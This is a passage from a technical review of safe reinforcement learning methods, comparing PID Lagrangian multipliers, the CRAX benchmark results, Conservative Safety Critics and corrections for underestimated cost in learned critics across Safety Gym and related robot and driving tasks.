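Another difference is that the 2019 version lacked the learned failure predictor, which estimated the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. Adding this probability to the cost gave the algorithm a safety margin. But when Achiam and colleagues ran CPO without the predictor, it still came close to satisfying the constraint. The missing predictor may have made the 2019 results worse, but it's unlikely to be the main cause.

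If the cost stays above the limit, a Lagrangian method keeps raising λ until the cost comes down, even if every prediction is slightly wrong. This is an advantage over CPO, which doesn't carry past violations forward from one update to the next. If CPO consistently underestimates how much each step will add to the cost, it can settle above the limit.

### PID control

Stooke and colleagues kept the memory and made the multiplier respond faster. They noticed that the usual update is a form of integral control, which engineers have long known to be prone to lag and overshoot. The standard remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term. The multiplier then becomes

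λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂)

Δ is the current excess, C − d. I is the running sum of the excesses, which the algorithm resets to 0 if it would become negative. ∂ is the recent increase in cost, or 0 if the cost has fallen. Each of the three K's sets the strength of one term. If K_P and K_D are 0, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

The proportional term depends only on the present excess, so it disappears as soon as the cost is back at the limit. If K_P and K_I are both 0.05, the model above behaves quite differently:

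| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode | 25 | 45 | 25 | 25 |
| New multiplier | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At update 2, the excess of 20 adds 1 to λ through the proportional term and another 1 through the integral term. One update later, the cost is back at the limit, so the proportional term is 0 and the integral term supplies the λ = 1 needed to keep the cost there. The strengths of the two terms are ideal for this model, and real training never goes this smoothly. But real training also needs the integral term, because the proportional term alone would vanish at the limit and the cost would start rising again.

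The derivative term can act before any violation. In the original cycle, the cost jumps from 5 to 25 just before it exceeds the limit. With K_D at 0.05, that jump alone would raise λ to 1 while the agent is still within the limit. Because ∂ is never negative, the term resists increases in cost but not decreases. In the experiments, Stooke and colleagues smoothed both new terms to reduce the effect of noisy measurements.

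The method was tested on four Safety Gym environments: Goal with Point, Button with Car, Goal with Doggo, and Button with Doggo. In Goal with Doggo at level 2, a larger K_I made the oscillations of the ordinary Lagrangian method smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but the return also fell. In Button with Doggo, a large K_I made the multiplier jump between extremes, so the agent had little chance to learn steadily from reward. With a proportional term and a moderate K_I, most of the oscillation disappeared and the return stayed high.

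In all four environments, the proportional term reduced the excess cost summed over training for a wide range of K_I. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in Button with Doggo. But only the tests with Point used the usual limit of 25. The limits were 50 in Button with Car and Goal with Doggo, and up to 200 in Button with Doggo, which allowed the agent to be unsafe in a fifth of its steps. These experiments are good evidence that PID control holds cost near a chosen limit, but weaker evidence that it works when the limit is tight.

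A more recent comparison found a smaller benefit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, measured how much of training PPO spent over the limit with different multiplier rules. They used two tasks available in the OmniSafe library, one with Car and one with a racing car:

| Multiplier rule | Car Push | Racecar Goal |
|---|---|---|
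| Ordinary Lagrangian | 68% | 81% |
| PID | 62% | 72% |
| ADRC | 42% | 47% |

The differences between the ordinary method and PID are smaller than the spread between runs, which was about 11 to 25 percentage points for PID. Zhang and colleagues propose active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which starts with a target equal to the agent's current cost and gradually lowers it to the limit, so some excess early on is by design. It also continually estimates other influences on the cost, such as changes in the policy, and corrects for them. Even so, PPO with ADRC was over the limit for more than 40% of training. With TRPO, ADRC brought the figure down to 29% and 34%.

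*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single multiplier with a neural network, trained by supervised regression rather than with the usual update.

### Results from CRAX

CRAX provides the broadest recent comparison of penalties and related methods, but it doesn't include an action filter, a recovery policy or a shield. Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as the 2019 experiments used for Point and Car, and ran 10 seeds instead of three. They tested 24 combinations of task and level. A method counts as safe in a combination if its average final cost is below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward wins.

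| Method | How it treats cost | Wins | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Penalty weight that grows while over the limit | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Constrained policy updates | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Reward step if within the limit, cost step if not | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Ordinary multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-PID | PID multiplier | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Cost | Fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
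| PPO-Sauté | Adds the safety budget to the agent's observations | 1 | 25% |

PPO-Lagrangian was the only method that was safe in every combination at levels 2 and 3, and it exceeded the cost limit only once, in Point Circle at level 1, with a cost of 25.3. But it won only twice, both times at level 1. It won Point Goal only because FOCOPS, which earned more reward (37.2 against 34.3), had a cost of 25.1, just over the limit.

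The strict cut-off at 25 also makes P3O look more dangerous than it is. P3O resembles a Lagrangian method, except that it multiplies its weight on cost by 1.1 while the agent is over the limit and by 0.9 otherwise. It was unsafe in seven combinations, with costs between 25.2 and 29.0. PPO-PID was unsafe in five, but its cost never exceeded 26.5. With a cut-off at 30, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O would have been safe everywhere. For comparison, PPO without constraints had a cost of 100 in the easiest version of Point Goal and 1,153 in the easiest version of Humanoid Velocity, in which a humanoid must keep to a speed limit.

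PPO-Lagrangian gets less reward partly because it sometimes keeps its cost far below the limit. In Point Goal at level 2, its reward was 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, compared with 64.1 at a cost of 23.4 for P3O and 73.3 at a cost of 24.6 for FOCOPS. General PPO settings unrelated to the multiplier may explain some of this difference.

When Tomilin and colleagues set the cost limit to 15, 25 or 35, PPO-Lagrangian adapted to it in all the environments. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

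Tomilin and colleagues also report cumulative violation for four of the methods at level 1. This is the average excess over the limit during training, as a share of the limit. P3O learned fastest on average but had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle, so its good results come with more unsafe behaviour during training.

PPO-PID had a lower cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit. PID control is supposed to bring this improvement, but PPO-Lagrangian looks safer by the final scores.

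The contrast between training and the final policy is sharpest on Humanoid Velocity. PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O all ended within the cost limit of 25, with costs of 12.0, 14.3 and 19.3, but all three had exceeded it during training. P3O's excess over the limit averaged more than 25 across the whole of training. FOCOPS never exceeded the limit, but it barely learned the task, with a reward of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian.

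In Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, by contrast, none of the four methods ever exceeded the limit. Even PPO without constraints ended within it, so staying within the limit on these two tasks is not evidence that a safety method is good.

All four methods clearly exceeded the limit in Point Push and Point Circle. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the fact that an agent must discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. Ray and colleagues made a related point in 2019, arguing that an agent that learns without a model or stored experience must keep having unsafe encounters to learn about them. They therefore considered methods with a memory or a model especially promising.

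CRAX includes one Lagrangian method that reuses stored data, SAC-Lagrangian, which Tomilin and colleagues tested on four tasks at level 1. Its final cost was within the limit on all four. In Humanoid Height it earned a reward of 4,988, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian. In Point Goal and Ant Velocity it earned less than PPO-Lagrangian, and its costs were only 5.4 and 0.4. Tomilin and colleagues don't report its cumulative violation on any of the four tasks, so it remains unclear whether reusing stored data made training safer.

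## Do conservative safety critics reduce failures during training?

In the original experiments, agents with a conservative safety critic had up to 50% fewer failures during training than agents trained with earlier methods. In a later re-implementation, agents with the critic also had fewer violations than agents trained with CPO on most tasks. But the method combines a conservative critic, an action filter and a Lagrangian penalty, and neither set of experiments shows how much the conservative part contributes. None of the tasks was a standard Safety Gym environment.

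Bharadhwaj and colleagues call their method Conservative Safety Critics (CSC). They count each episode that ends in failure as a violation. In each round of training, the agent runs a batch of episodes while the critic filters its actions. The program then adds the new steps to its stored data and updates the critic, the policy and the multiplier. The critic can therefore go on learning from old failures.

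### How the critic learns to overestimate danger

The critic's training loss has two parts. The first is the usual error, half the squared difference between the critic's estimate and the right-hand side of the recursion for future failure. The second is

α × (average estimate for recorded actions − average estimate for the policy's actions)

Training minimizes the sum of the two terms, which lowers the estimates for actions in the stored data and raises them for actions the current policy would choose in the same states. The weight α sets the strength of this effect. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, a 2020 method for learning from a fixed set of data, which deliberately underestimates future reward. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign so that their critic overestimates danger.

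The effect is easiest to see if the critic is a table with a separate entry for every state and action. The loss is then smallest when

estimate = target + α × (p / q − 1)

Here the target is the right-hand side of the recursion, p is the probability that the current policy chooses the action, and q is the action's share of the recorded actions in that state. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set α to 0.5. If an action makes up 20% of the record, its estimate rises by 0.5 when the policy chooses it 40% of the time and falls by 0.25 when the policy chooses it 10% of the time.

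The critic therefore overestimates danger only on average over the policy's own choices, and it can underestimate the danger of an action that the policy now chooses less often than before. This could be a problem for the filter, which draws up to 100 actions and favours those with low estimates. An action that the policy chooses 5% of the time will almost certainly appear among 100 samples.

If the filter keeps rejecting an action that the policy still proposes, the action rarely enters the stored data. The ratio p / q is then high, and the estimate rises further. The higher estimate is useful if the action is dangerous, but if the action is safe, the agent has little chance of finding out.

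### A filter threshold close to zero

An action passes the filter if the critic's estimate is at most

ε = (1 − γ) × (χ − recent failure rate)

where χ is the limit on the probability of failure per episode, and the recent failure rate is the share of failed episodes in the previous round. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a discount factor γ of 0.99 and, in their main comparison, a limit of 0.03. The threshold then depends on recent failures as follows:

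| Recent failure rate | Threshold ε |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0003 |
| 1% | 0.0002 |
| 3% | 0 |
| 10% | −0.0007 |
| 50% | −0.0047 |

Training starts as if the recent failure rate equaled the limit, so the first threshold is 0. Once recent failures exceed the limit, the threshold is negative, and an action can pass only if the conservative term has pushed its estimate below zero. If none passes, the agent takes the least dangerous of its 100 sampled actions.

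The threshold can also jump from one round to the next. If a round has 33 episodes or fewer, a single failure puts the failure rate above 3%, so the threshold is either 0.0003 or negative.

It is unclear whether the threshold affects the agent's behaviour. According to the paper's main text, the program draws 100 actions and takes the least dangerous of those that pass the threshold, or the least dangerous of all if none pass. Either way it takes the least dangerous of the 100, so the threshold would have no effect. However, the appendix describes 100 as a maximum, which suggests that the program stops at the first action that passes, in which case the threshold would matter.

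The critic's threshold for rejecting actions may be very strict. Suppose an agent fails in 3% of its 500-step episodes, exactly the allowed limit, and the risk is the same at every step. The risk per step is then about 0.00006, and the discounted risk that the critic estimates is about 0.006. That would be 20 times the highest possible threshold, so even a perfectly accurate critic would reject every action of an agent that satisfies the constraint.

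The conservative term makes the filter even stricter. With α at 0.5, the estimate for a completely safe action exceeds 0.0003 if the policy chooses that action just 0.06% more often than it appears in the record. A neural network won't match the tabular formula this exactly, but the agent probably spends much of its training taking the least dangerous of 100 sampled actions.

The filter is stricter than the proof requires. The proof needs a limit only on the cost advantage, which is the estimate for an action minus the policy's average estimate in that state, but the filter applies that limit to the whole estimate. In a state where every action is somewhat dangerous, all the advantages may be small even when all the estimates are far above the threshold.

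Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, argue that filters based on the whole estimate can be overly conservative in such states. Their own method, SAILR, compares the proposed action with what a backup policy would do. The backup policy takes over only if

Q(s, proposed action) − Q(s, backup action) > η

where η is a small threshold. If the backup policy would be just as dangerous, the agent keeps its own action and can continue to explore.

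A good threshold also depends on the critic. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares learned safety critics with exact answers for a double integrator, a simple system in which the agent controls only acceleration. The SQRL critic correctly identified most safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. SQRL tunes its threshold for each task, whereas CSC calculates it from the formula.

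### The penalty in the policy update

Like PPO-Lagrangian, CSC trains the policy with a Lagrangian penalty:

reward advantage − λ / (1 − γ) × cost advantage

The cost advantage comes from the conservative critic. As in TRPO, a limit δ on the change in the policy keeps each update small. The multiplier changes according to the rule

new λ = max(0, λ + K × (recent failure rate + average cost advantage / (1 − γ) − χ))

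with a step size K of 0.04. (The appendix prints the rule with the opposite sign, which would lower the multiplier while the agent is over the limit. This looks like a misprint, because the paper's own objective leads to the version above.)

With an accurate critic, the average cost advantage of the current policy is zero, so the update reduces to the ordinary Lagrangian rule. A conservative critic overestimates this advantage, and the rule multiplies the overestimate by 100. An average overestimate of 0.0003 therefore has the same effect as a 3% failure rate, so the multiplier could rise even if the agent never failed.

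The conservative critic therefore acts through both the penalty and the filter, and in each it has much the same effect as lowering the limit on failures. A designer could get part of this effect from an ordinary Lagrangian method by setting a stricter limit.

### When the failure bound means something

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that the updated policy fails in an episode. With high probability, their Theorem 1 states,

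P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the error from estimating the failure rate on a limited number of episodes, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate of the cost advantage. The quantity ε_C, which is unrelated to the filter threshold ε, is the new policy's largest absolute expected cost advantage in any state. The last term has the same form as the bound for CPO.

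The appendix gives a γ of 0.99 and a δ of 0.01. The last term is then

√0.02 × 0.99 × ε_C / 0.0001 ≈ 1,400 × ε_C

A bound on a probability is informative only if it is below 1. With a limit of 0.03, no sampling error and no overestimate, ε_C has to be below about 0.0007. This means that the new policy's choice of action can't change the expected danger by more than 0.07 percentage points in any state. If ε_C were 0.1, which seems plausible close to a trap, the bound would be about 140. To bring it below 1, the designer would have to make δ about 20,000 times smaller, which would make learning extremely slow.

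The overestimate Δ is supposed to make up for this. The term containing it is 100 × Δ, so Δ has to be more than 14 times ε_C to bring the bound below the limit χ. Nobody can calculate ε_C before the update, because it depends on the new policy, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues use 2, the only value certain to be large enough. Their condition then requires an average overestimate of more than 28, which is impossible because they cap the critic's estimates at 1. With the paper's settings, the theorem therefore can't guarantee in advance that the next policy will stay within the limit.

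The proof also assumes that every action the agent takes has passed the filter, and it applies the same condition to the average action of the updated policy. The assumption fails when none of 100 sampled actions passes and the agent takes the least dangerous one. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate, but report that the agent stays within the limit for most of training. They also note that if the critic greatly overestimated the danger, the agent would have no acceptable action, so they stop sampling after 100 attempts.

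Two further theorems are less relevant to the experiments. Theorem 2 states that the safety constraint slows learning only slightly, but its argument relies on a multiplier that falls at every update, even while the agent is over the limit.

Under Theorem 3, total failures grow with the square root of the number of training steps, so an agent that trains four times as long has only about twice as many failures. The case for CSC still depends on its experimental results, because the theorem requires the limit χ to shrink steadily during training, whereas the experiments use fixed limits. The bound also grows with the number of possible states and actions, which is infinite for a robot with continuous positions and controls.

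### The original experiments

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks, with four seeds each and episodes of 500 steps. In two of the tasks, a point-like robot or a car has to reach a goal and avoid traps. They adapted only the car task from Safety Gym. The robot's health starts at 25 and drops by 1 for each step in a trap, and the episode ends in failure if health reaches 0. An episode with 24 steps in traps therefore counts as safe, although its cost in Safety Gym would be 24.

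In two other tasks, a robot arm pushes a block across a table. The agent fails if the block topples over in one task, or if the centre of the block leaves a marked area in the other. In the last task, a four-legged robot has to walk without falling. This is so difficult that every method started with a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

| Method | What it does about failures |
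|---|---|
| Base | Nothing (ordinary TRPO) |
| BaseShaped | Subtracts 10 from the reward for a failure |
| CPO | Limits expected failures at each policy update |
| Q-ensembles | Uses 20 safety critics, adapted from *Leave no Trace* |
| CSC | Uses a conservative critic, a filter and a multiplier |

CSC had fewer failures than the other methods, and its reward was comparable or better, even compared with the unconstrained agent. CPO and Q-ensembles also eventually reached a failure rate near zero, but CSC got there much sooner. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come early in training, when the theoretical guarantee doesn't hold.

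It's hard to say how large the benefit is, because the paper plots cumulative failures for all five tasks but doesn't list the counts. "Up to 50%" is a best case rather than an average. The captions also give different limits, 0.03 for the main comparison and 0.05 for the complete results in the appendix.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also varied the limit and found, as they had predicted, that a lower limit led to fewer failures but slower learning. With a limit of 0, the threshold is never positive, so the filter is as strict as it can be, but there were still quite a few failures. They attribute these mainly to the critic's errors at the start of training, when it has been trained on few failures or none.

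The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. With a limit of 3%, an agent exactly at the limit would fail 15 times in 500 episodes, so these agents presumably failed more often than that. Few laboratories could afford to break 15 walking robots, though that many failures may be acceptable in a simulator.

Two more tests, both on the car task, suggest that better information about danger helps. In the first, every method started with 1,000 recorded steps, labeled by whether the car was in a trap. All the methods had fewer failures, and CSC improved the most. In the second, the critic learned from every step in a trap instead of only from the final failure, and CSC again had fewer failures than the baselines. This test is fairer to CPO, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues consider poorly suited to a signal that marks only failures.

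### Is it the conservative term that helps?

CSC differs from its unconstrained baseline in several ways at once, so the experiments can't show which difference matters. The paper doesn't include the obvious test of setting α to 0, which would leave an ordinary safety critic with the same filter and penalty.

In the reported runs, performance was nearly the same with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5. This is reassuring for anyone choosing a value, but it's strange if the conservative term is important, because in the tabular formula a hundredfold increase in α makes the correction a hundred times larger. Either the smallest value was already enough, or the term contributed little and the filter and the penalty produced most of the effect.

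Q-ensembles comes closest to testing the conservative term because it also uses learned estimates of danger. But it replaces the conservative loss with an ensemble of 20 critics and builds on a method with a different design, so either change could explain a difference in results.

The comparison also lacks a plain Lagrangian baseline. BaseShaped uses only a fixed penalty, and CPO was worse than ordinary Lagrangian methods at meeting the cost limit on Safety Gym, so CSC may have beaten the weaker kind of constrained method. An ordinary Lagrangian method, perhaps with a stricter limit, might have achieved much of the same reduction in failures.

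### What happened when others ran CSC

Wagener and colleagues ran the missing comparison between a Lagrangian baseline, much like PPO-Lagrangian, and their version of CSC, which is the same algorithm with a conservative critic that filters actions. They tested both, along with CPO and SAILR, on two tasks outside Safety Gym. One is a version of the Circle task with a point-like robot (10 seeds). In the other, a simulated half-cheetah must keep one part of its body within a set height range while running forward (8 seeds).

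Wagener and colleagues discuss the baselines as a group and show individual results only as curves, so they don't say how much the filter adds to the Lagrangian method. They report that SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations than any of the baselines, including CSC, on the half-cheetah task, so the conservative filter evidently let through many violations that could have been avoided.

SAILR had considerable help, however, whereas CSC had to learn about danger from its own failures. On the point task, SAILR started with a backup policy that could brake, and its estimates of danger came from either a model of the robot or a network trained on 10 million examples. On the half-cheetah task, it also had a model of the robot. When Wagener and colleagues limited SAILR to a plain failure signal on the point task, only the version with an exact model combined safe training with a high reward.

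Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) report failure counts in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*. The original CSC code wasn't available, so they wrote their own version, with a filter that resamples actions until the conservative critic judges one safe. Unlike the original, their version uses a learning algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains the policy partly on simulated data. Their description doesn't mention a Lagrangian penalty, so their experiment mainly tests the conservative critic and the filter.

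They ran 10 control tasks, none of them from Safety Gym, with nine seeds each. A violation here means that the agent enters one of a fixed set of unsafe states. On two of the tasks, neither CPO nor CSC had any violations. The results for the other eight were:

| Task | CPO | CSC | Change with CSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 684 | 137 | −80% |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | −49% |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | +1% |
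| Noisy road (2D) | 286 | 37 | −87% |
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | −82% |
| Obstacle 2 | 5,592 | 1,773 | −68% |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | +35% |
| Road (2D) | 103 | 64 | −38% |

CSC had fewer violations than CPO on six of the eight tasks, and on four of them the reduction was well over 50%. Across all eight tasks, it had about 40% fewer violations in total. But it did no better than CPO on Mountain car and clearly worse on Pendulum. So the benefit extends beyond the original tasks, but not reliably.

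Some of the reduction in these counts may come from the different learning algorithm rather than the critic. Anderson and colleagues used the original version of CPO, which learns only from real experience, whereas their CSC agent also trained in its learned model. They didn't run the CSC agent without a filter, so their results don't isolate the critic's effect.

Anderson and colleagues mainly compare CSC with their own method, SPICE, a shield that looks five steps ahead in a learned model. SPICE had fewer violations than CSC on average but more on Cruise control, Car racing and Obstacle 2. They suggest that CSC did better on these three partly because its critic can predict failures further ahead. But they argue that such a critic needs several unsafe runs before it can make useful predictions.

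Some evidence from Safety Gym supports a related idea. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) presents an off-policy algorithm with its own conservative loss. On level 1 Goal tasks with Car and Point, the algorithm earned the highest reward and had fewer violations during training than the Lagrangian baselines, including PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian. With Car, removing the conservative loss increased violations and reduced reward. The original CSC experiments lack this kind of test, but it covers only one environment and a different algorithm.

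CSC would need changes to run on the standard Safety Gym tasks. Its critic would have to estimate a count of unsafe steps instead of a probability, so the cap of 1 would no longer apply. With the usual limit of 25, the threshold formula would give at most 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. An agent that spread 25 unsafe steps evenly over an episode would have an estimate of about 2.5, ten times the threshold. The filter would therefore reject behaviour that the benchmark allows, and CSC would probably end up with a low cost and a low reward, much like PPO-Lagrangian in the 2019 results.

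## Why do learned critics underestimate danger, and does correcting it help?

A learned cost critic always makes some errors, and a policy trained to lower its predicted cost drifts towards the actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The critic then learns from those choices, so its estimates end up too low on average. Several methods correct for this bias, and agents trained with them usually exceed the cost limit less often. But nearly all of these methods also change something else, so there is little direct evidence that the smaller bias is what reduces violations.

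A violation here means an average cost per episode above the limit, except in the driving tasks, where the figures count individual unsafe events.

### How picking the lowest estimate creates a bias

Suppose an agent can choose between three actions, each with a true future cost of 10. The critic's estimate for each action is 7, 10 or 13 with equal probability, and the three errors are independent, so each estimate is right on average. The agent takes the action with the lowest estimate. There are 27 equally likely combinations:

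| Lowest of the three estimates | 7 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of combinations | 19 | 7 | 1 |

The lowest estimate averages (19 × 7 + 7 × 10 + 1 × 13) / 27 = 8. The true cost of every action is 10, so the critic underestimates the cost of the chosen action by 2 on average.

The recursion then carries the error back to earlier steps. If the estimate for the next action is 2 too low, the target for the step before it is 2γ too low, and the choice of action at that earlier step can add to the underestimate.

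In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz described the opposite error, in which an agent overestimates its reward because it always picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The agent can discover this mistake by trying the action. An agent that underestimates a danger can learn the same way, but only by causing the harm.

Training adjusts most policies in this field towards lower predicted cost, rather than choosing from a list of actions. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that this leads to the same underestimation if the steps are small. The effect should be strongest while the agent is over its cost limit. When the multiplier is 0, predicted cost doesn't affect the policy's updates, so they don't favour low estimates.

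Gao and colleagues measured the bias in two on-policy methods, CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, by comparing the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low during training in both methods.

Critics can also underestimate danger because their training data contains too few examples of it. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) report that critics underestimated cost early in training on Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. They attribute this to the scarcity of cost signals. A critic trained on data with few costs can learn to predict little or no cost, whichever action the agent picks.

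### Where a low estimate does damage

An action filter lets a dangerous action through when the critic underestimates its danger. In a Lagrangian method, the harm from an underestimate depends on how the algorithm adjusts the multiplier.

Many off-policy methods adjust it using the critic's estimate rather than the measured cost per episode. Li and colleagues convert the limit on an episode's cost into a limit on the estimate:

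limit on the estimate = episode limit × (1 − γᵀ) / (T × (1 − γ))

Their navigation tasks have a cost limit of 10 per episode, episodes of T = 400 steps and a γ of 0.975, which together give a limit of 1 on the critic's estimate. If the agent incurs a cost of 15 per episode, spread evenly, an accurate critic would estimate 1.5 and the multiplier would rise. A critic that is 0.5 too low would estimate 1, exactly the limit, so the multiplier would not change.

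PPO-Lagrangian and the PID method adjust the multiplier using measured cost, so the critic's underestimates don't directly distort it. The critic affects only the cost advantages. If it underestimates every state by the same amount, the error shifts all the advantages equally and doesn't change which action looks safer. In these methods, underestimation is harmful mainly when it is larger in dangerous states than in safe ones.

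### Extra cost where the estimate may be wrong

An early correction is CAP, the method of Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. CAP plans with a learned model of the environment, and a planner can exploit errors in a model much as a policy exploits errors in a critic. The planner therefore uses an inflated cost:

inflated cost = c + κ × u

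Here u measures the model's uncertainty about an action, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. In a small environment, u can be 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. An action tried once then gets ten times the penalty of one tried 100 times. Unlike a correction based on past failures, the penalty also covers dangers the agent has never encountered.

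Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes any policy that satisfies the inflated constraint safe in the real environment, with high probability. However, the proof requires a very large penalty. With 100 states, four actions, 100 tries of each action in each state, 95% confidence and a γ of 0.99, the penalty is about 113 per step, although the true cost per step is at most 1. They acknowledge that there may be no policy that satisfies such a constraint. In practice, CAP raises κ if the last episode's cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below.

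MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), the method of Gao and colleagues, uses past unsafe states instead. It stores the states in which the latest policy incurred a cost, and adds a bonus to the critic's target near them:

target = c + β × bonus + γ × E[Q(s′,a′)]

The bonus depends on the distance to the ten nearest stored states, each of which contributes 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001). The program sums these contributions, takes the square root and normalises the result. A stored state at distance 0 contributes 1, while one at distance 0.1 contributes about 0.09, so the extra cost falls quickly with distance from known unsafe states.

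The weight β rises when the critic's estimate is below the observed discounted cost and falls when the estimate is above it. β also shrinks towards 0 as training goes on. The proof that the critic converges to the true cost depends on this shrinking, because a permanent bonus would keep the estimate too high.

### Several critics instead of one

Another approach is to train several critics from different starting points and combine their estimates. The example with three actions shows why the way of combining them matters. Suppose all the critics make independent errors of the same size:

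| Estimate used for each action | Average of the lowest estimate (true cost 10) |
|---|---|
| One critic | 8.00 |
| Mean of two critics | 8.56 |
| Mean of six critics | 9.16 |
| Higher of two critics | 9.62 |

Averaging several critics' estimates reduces the noise and therefore the bias. Taking the higher of two estimates reduces the bias more and needs fewer critics, but it overestimates an action's cost by 1.33 on average if the agent didn't choose that action for its low estimate. Neither method helps if the critics all make the same errors, and critics that learn from the same data often make similar ones.

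*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), which uses an upper confidence bound, the mean of the critics' estimates plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The policy therefore treats an action as more dangerous when the critics' estimates for it differ more. CAL also adds a penalty that grows with the square of the predicted excess over the limit.

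COX-Q, the method of Li and colleagues, has five cost critics, each of which predicts a range of possible costs instead of one average. In the speed-limit tasks, COX-Q pools these predictions, sorts them and discards the lowest few before calculating the target. In the navigation tasks, it discards none and trains the policy on a pessimistic estimate based on the worse half of the range.

COX-Q also changes how the agent explores. Ordinary optimistic exploration shifts the agent's action towards higher possible reward. COX-Q shortens that shift if the predicted average cost would otherwise exceed the limit. If the predicted cost is already too high, it searches for a direction that both raises reward and lowers cost. Li and colleagues point out that none of this controls the cost of exploration early in training, while the critics are still inaccurate.

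*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALGD, which uses the plain average of six cost critics, both in the target and in training the policy. ALGD's diffusion policy starts from a random action and refines it in five steps, so it can represent several very different good actions in the same state. ALGD also uses a squared penalty like CAL's, which makes the refinement steps more stable near the limit.

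CSC, by comparison, uses a single critic whose loss raises the danger estimates for actions that the current policy favours, which are most exposed to this bias.

### Guiding the policy and leaving the target alone

The SGPC method (Safety-Guiding Policy Constraint) of Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, doesn't change the critic's target at all. During each policy update, it tries small random changes to the policy's action and picks the one with the lowest value of

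0.1 × size of the change + max(0, estimated cost − offset − d)

Training then pulls the policy towards the changed action. The pull has its own multiplier, which never falls, so it returns at full strength if the policy leaves the safe region again. This is meant to reduce the oscillation seen in ordinary Lagrangian methods. The agent still takes its original action in the environment, so SGPC is not an action filter.

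The offset is the critics' average estimate minus the average discounted cost in recent episodes. If the estimates average 2 too low, the offset is −2, and subtracting it raises every estimate by 2. Liu and colleagues call it a heuristic, because the two averages come from different states and cover different numbers of remaining steps.

The search might bring back some of the original problem, since it favours changes whose cost the critic underestimates. If so, a larger search should make the problem worse, but the results show no consistent trend. In a speed-limit task with a one-legged hopper, the final cost was 4.0 with 16 candidates, 41.9 with 64, 18.9 with 256 and 1.0 with 1,024.

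### What the experiments found

All four recent methods have results on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium or close variants of them:

| Method | Tasks | Seeds | Training steps | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | 4 navigation, 4 speed-limit | 6 | 10 million | 25 |
| COX-Q | 5 navigation, 4 speed-limit, 3 driving | 10, but 1 for driving | 512,000 for driving | 10 for navigation, 0.01 for driving |
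| ALGD | Navigation (Button and Push), 4 speed-limit | 10 | Shown on plots | Shown on plots |
| SGPC | 3 navigation, 5 speed-limit | 5 | 1 or 3 million | 25, also 15 and 5 |

None of the four papers includes CSC or Recovery RL as a baseline. The comparisons are with Lagrangian and other constrained methods, so they can't show whether a better critic would help an agent that filters its actions or hands over control.

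Gao and colleagues compare MICE with the PID Lagrangian method, with CUP (which projects policy updates back towards the constraint), and with Sauté and Simmer, two methods that add the remaining safety budget to the agent's observations. MICE reduced violations during training and earned similar or higher rewards. On the speed-limit tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. The results are learning curves, so there are no exact figures for final cost or total excess.

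Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with four on-policy baselines and four off-policy ones, including CAL and a Lagrangian method with two cost critics. On the speed-limit tasks, COX-Q's cost was almost zero in tests and stayed near or below the limit during training. (The main text gives that limit as 5 and the appendix as 25.) On the navigation tasks, its cost exceeded the limit early on and later settled below it, both in training and in tests.

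The driving tasks provide actual counts. A simulated car must overtake on a highway, cross an intersection and turn at a T-junction, in each case among other vehicles. The training column below counts collisions and departures from the road after the first 5,120 steps. Each figure is the total for the three scenarios, with 2,000 test episodes in each:

| Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in tests | Timeouts in tests |
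|---|---|---|---|
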